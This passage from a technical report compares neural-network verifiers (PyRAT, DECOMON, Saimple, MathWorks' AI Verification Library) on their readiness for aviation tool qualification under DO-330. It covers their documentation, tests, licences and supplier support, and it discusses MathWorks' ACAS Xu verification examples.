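DECOMON is the only one of the three with public tests. According to Airbus's release notes, the developers measure code coverage and run the code examples in the documentation as tests. This is good practice for a research library, but an applicant would still have to match the tests to operational requirements and write tests for any requirements not covered.

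DECOMON is easy to install without fixing the version. In July, ANITI (2026) still told participants in a DECOMON session to install it directly from the "refactor" branch. This fetches whatever the branch contains at the time, so two engineers who install it a month apart may get different programs. The applicant can avoid this by recording the exact commit of DECOMON and the exact versions of Keras and the other libraries it needs.

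There is little public information about DECOMON's faults. The release notes end in January 2024. A catalogue entry for the Airbus repository lists nine open issues but zero issue reports in total, probably because GitHub counts proposed code changes as issues. DECOMON has very few users, so the lack of bug reports is only weak evidence that it works correctly.

CEA-List doesn't appear to publish release notes or a list of faults for PyRAT. However, Lemesle and colleagues openly describe the tool's limits, including that its sound mode runs only on CPUs. CEA-List offers a full user guide and tutorials for CAISAR, the platform that can call PyRAT. These help users write properties but cannot replace a manual for PyRAT itself.

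Numalis publishes neither a manual nor release notes for Saimple, and its product page lacks the details a tester would need. The Saimple entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools repeats Numalis's general description, and its section for users' experiences is empty.

Saimple's automatic reports are useful for documenting the network it analyzes. Numalis promotes them as material for regulatory documentation, and its slides also list traceability to requirements and comparisons before and after a correction. A qualification file would need documents about Saimple itself that show an authority why it should trust the tool.

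In the table, "not public" means the maker may have the item but has not published it. "Absent" means the public project or its licence shows that the item does not exist.

| Item | PyRAT | DECOMON | Saimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational requirements | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| User manual | Short guidance in the tool paper; full manual not public | Public guide and tutorials | Not public |
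| Method and soundness argument | Public, without a proof of each formula | Public for CROWN; partial for Airbus's own changes | Not public |
| Source code | Not public | Public | Not public |
| Tests | Competition results public; internal tests not public | Public, but not linked to operational requirements | MLEAP experiments public; internal tests not public |
| Known limits | Public | Partly public | Partly public, through MLEAP |
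| Fixed version | Not public | Four packages up to January 2024; absent for the newest code | Not public |
| Record of problems | Not public | Release notes up to January 2024; absent for the newest code, apart from its change history | Not public |
| Licence | From CEA, free for academic research | MIT | Commercial |
| Support | Terms not public | Binding commitment absent | Maintenance and training offered; terms not public |

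An item listed as "not public" is a minor obstacle if the maker will share it under a confidentiality agreement, but someone still has to produce any item listed as "absent".

### What an experienced supplier provides

MathWorks, which makes MATLAB and Simulink, has supplied aviation customers with qualification material for years. According to its *DO Qualification Kit (for DO-178 and DO-254)*, the kit contains qualification plans, operational requirements, test cases and test procedures for specific versions of its verification tools. The customer adapts the documents to the project and runs the tests. MathWorks stresses that the kit does not "prequalify" a tool and that the user remains responsible. The company explains in its training video *Tool Qualification* that DO-330 requires checking the tool where the customer has installed it.

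Vector sells a similar package for its VectorCAST test tools, with operational requirements, test cases and procedures. An applicant who has used such packages to qualify tools would probably expect something like them from the maker of a network verifier.

The closest product in the MathWorks DO Qualification Kit is Polyspace Code Prover, which uses abstract interpretation to look for run-time errors in C and C++ code. *Products Supported by DO Qualification Kit* lists it as a DO-178C verification tool for every release from R2013b to R2026b. MathWorks therefore already knows how to prepare qualification material for a sound static analyser.

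It has not yet done so for neural networks. The R2026b list consists mainly of Simulink and Polyspace tools. It includes neither MathWorks's network verifier, the AI Verification Library, nor Deep Learning Toolbox, which the library extends. A customer who wanted to qualify the library in late 2026 would have to write the documents and tests without a kit.

MathWorks' *Verify an Airborne Deep Learning System* describes a network that finds runway signs in camera images, and it refers readers to a case study in the DO Qualification Kit. The example covers a level D system and a level C version that combines two different level D networks. It checks them with test data, maps of the pixels that influenced a detection, and a monitor for unfamiliar images. Despite its reference to the kit, the example has no bearing on whether the AI Verification Library is qualified, because it is about certifying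 a network and does not run a network verifier.

### The library's ACAS Xu example

MathWorks' *AI Verification Library for Deep Learning Toolbox* is better documented for users than PyRAT or Saimple. Its page gives the date of the latest update (26 January 2026), the compatible MATLAB releases and a contact for technical support. *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, also from MathWorks, covers all 45 early ACAS Xu networks, from formal proofs to simulated encounters in Simulink.

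MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, an early step, deals with two aircraft that are 15,000 feet apart and will collide unless one of them turns. The network advises one aircraft to make a weak right turn. MathWorks' library proves that this advice stays the same if both speeds change by up to 3%. At 8%, its default method, CROWN, returns "unproven". The proof succeeds if the user either splits the range of the other aircraft's speed in two or switches to α-CROWN, which optimises the linear bounds.

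At 25%, α-CROWN also returns "unproven", and a random search finds speeds at which the network advises "clear of conflict". MathWorks considers this advice sensible because the intruder is slow enough at those speeds for the drone to continue safely. As with Airbus's limits on structural stress, the counterexample reveals a problem with the property, since the correct advice changes within that range.

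The same page shows why operational requirements must define each answer exactly. The library returns "violated" only when it can show that the network gives the wrong class for every input in the range. If only some inputs get the wrong class, it returns "unproven". PyRAT, by contrast, returns "False" as soon as it has one counterexample. An applicant who replaced one tool with the other and kept the same requirements would misread some of the results.

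MathWorks' *Define and Verify AI Constituent Requirements for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* turns the ten standard properties into 186 requirements, one for each network a property applies to. Each requirement has a test, and the report on a failed test includes the counterexample. In one counterexample, the intruder is 55,950 feet away and much slower than the drone, yet the network ranks "clear of conflict" last. An engineer can confirm this by running the network once on that input.

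However, these tests read the verifier's results from a saved file instead of running the verifier, and they use a file supplied by MathWorks if the user has not created one. If a team retrained its networks and forgot to repeat the analysis, the tests could pass because of proofs about the old weights. This is acceptable in a demonstration, but in a certification project the team would have to link the results to the exact weights, for example with a checksum (a short code that changes if the file it is computed from changes).

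Since release R2026a, MATLAB users can also call α,β-CROWN, the verifier that has repeatedly won the annual competition. According to the MathWorks example *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, the company supplies the interface and the Verified Intelligence research group develops the verifier. Before verification, the example rescales the network's first and last layers to match the competition's units and exports the result to ONNX, so the proof is about the exported copy. It then sets 17 options, which follow the research group's competition settings.

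An applicant would have to justify the rescaling and the export, and show that no choice of options can make the tool unsound. MathWorks's usual qualification material would cover little of this, even if the company extended it to the interface, because someone else's code produces the proof. The example runs on a GPU by default if one is available, and MathWorks does not discuss rounding error there.

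### Open code or a responsible supplier

At TQL-5, the applicant treats the tool largely as a black box and doesn't need its source code. Having someone who reports faults and answers questions is therefore more useful than being able to inspect the code. DECOMON's MIT licence provides the software "as is", without warranty, so nobody has to warn the applicant if another user finds an error in its bounds years later.

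Open code has a clearer advantage in the long term. Airliners stay in service for decades, and the applicant must be able to repeat the analysis whenever the network changes. Anyone can keep a copy of DECOMON and repair it, though they would have to keep old versions of Keras running or adapt DECOMON to new ones. A customer of Numalis depends on a small company that could close or drop the product. The usual protection is an escrow agreement, under which a third party holds the source code and releases it if the supplier fails.

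A verifier's method can be public even if the tool is not open. MathWorks sells its library but names the published method behind it, and CEA-List has published PyRAT's method while keeping the code closed. Numalis offers maintenance for Saimple, but until it also discloses the method, customers will need its help to make the soundness argument that DO-333 requires.

Unusually, Airbus is both DECOMON's maker and a likely applicant. It can assign its own engineers to write the missing requirements and tests, and it may already have unpublished documents. Another aircraft maker would get the same code without those engineers.

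An applicant could also reduce the amount of software to qualify. Much of PyRAT's computation goes into searching for good multipliers for its constrained zonotopes, but any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound. If PyRAT saved the ones it found, a much smaller program could use them to rebuild the enclosures and recompute the bound. The applicant would then qualify that program instead of PyRAT. CEA-List would have to cooperate, since PyRAT would need to export the multipliers.

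### No qualification on public record

As of early December 2026, no public record shows that anyone has qualified PyRAT, DECOMON or Saimple under DO-330, or that an aviation authority has accepted a proof from one of them as part of an approval. The same is true of MathWorks's AI Verification Library.

Some published statements could be mistaken for claims of approval. Lemesle and colleagues report that the work with PyRAT gave Airbus a "certification approach" for ACAS Xu based on the draft of ED-324. Such an approach is a plan for making the case to an authority. CEA-List's account of PyRAT's industrial users mentions no approval. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* describes the MLEAP work as an evaluation of selected methods and tools on three aviation cases, so Saimple's part in it was also research.

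A tool could be qualified without a public record, because applicants submit these files to authorities in confidence and published approvals rarely name tools. But the first qualified network verifier would be valuable publicity for its maker. In its slides, Numalis mentions ten innovation awards, two catalogues of trustworthy AI tools and Saimple's integration into IBM's watsonx.governance platform, and it would surely mention a qualification if Saimple had one.
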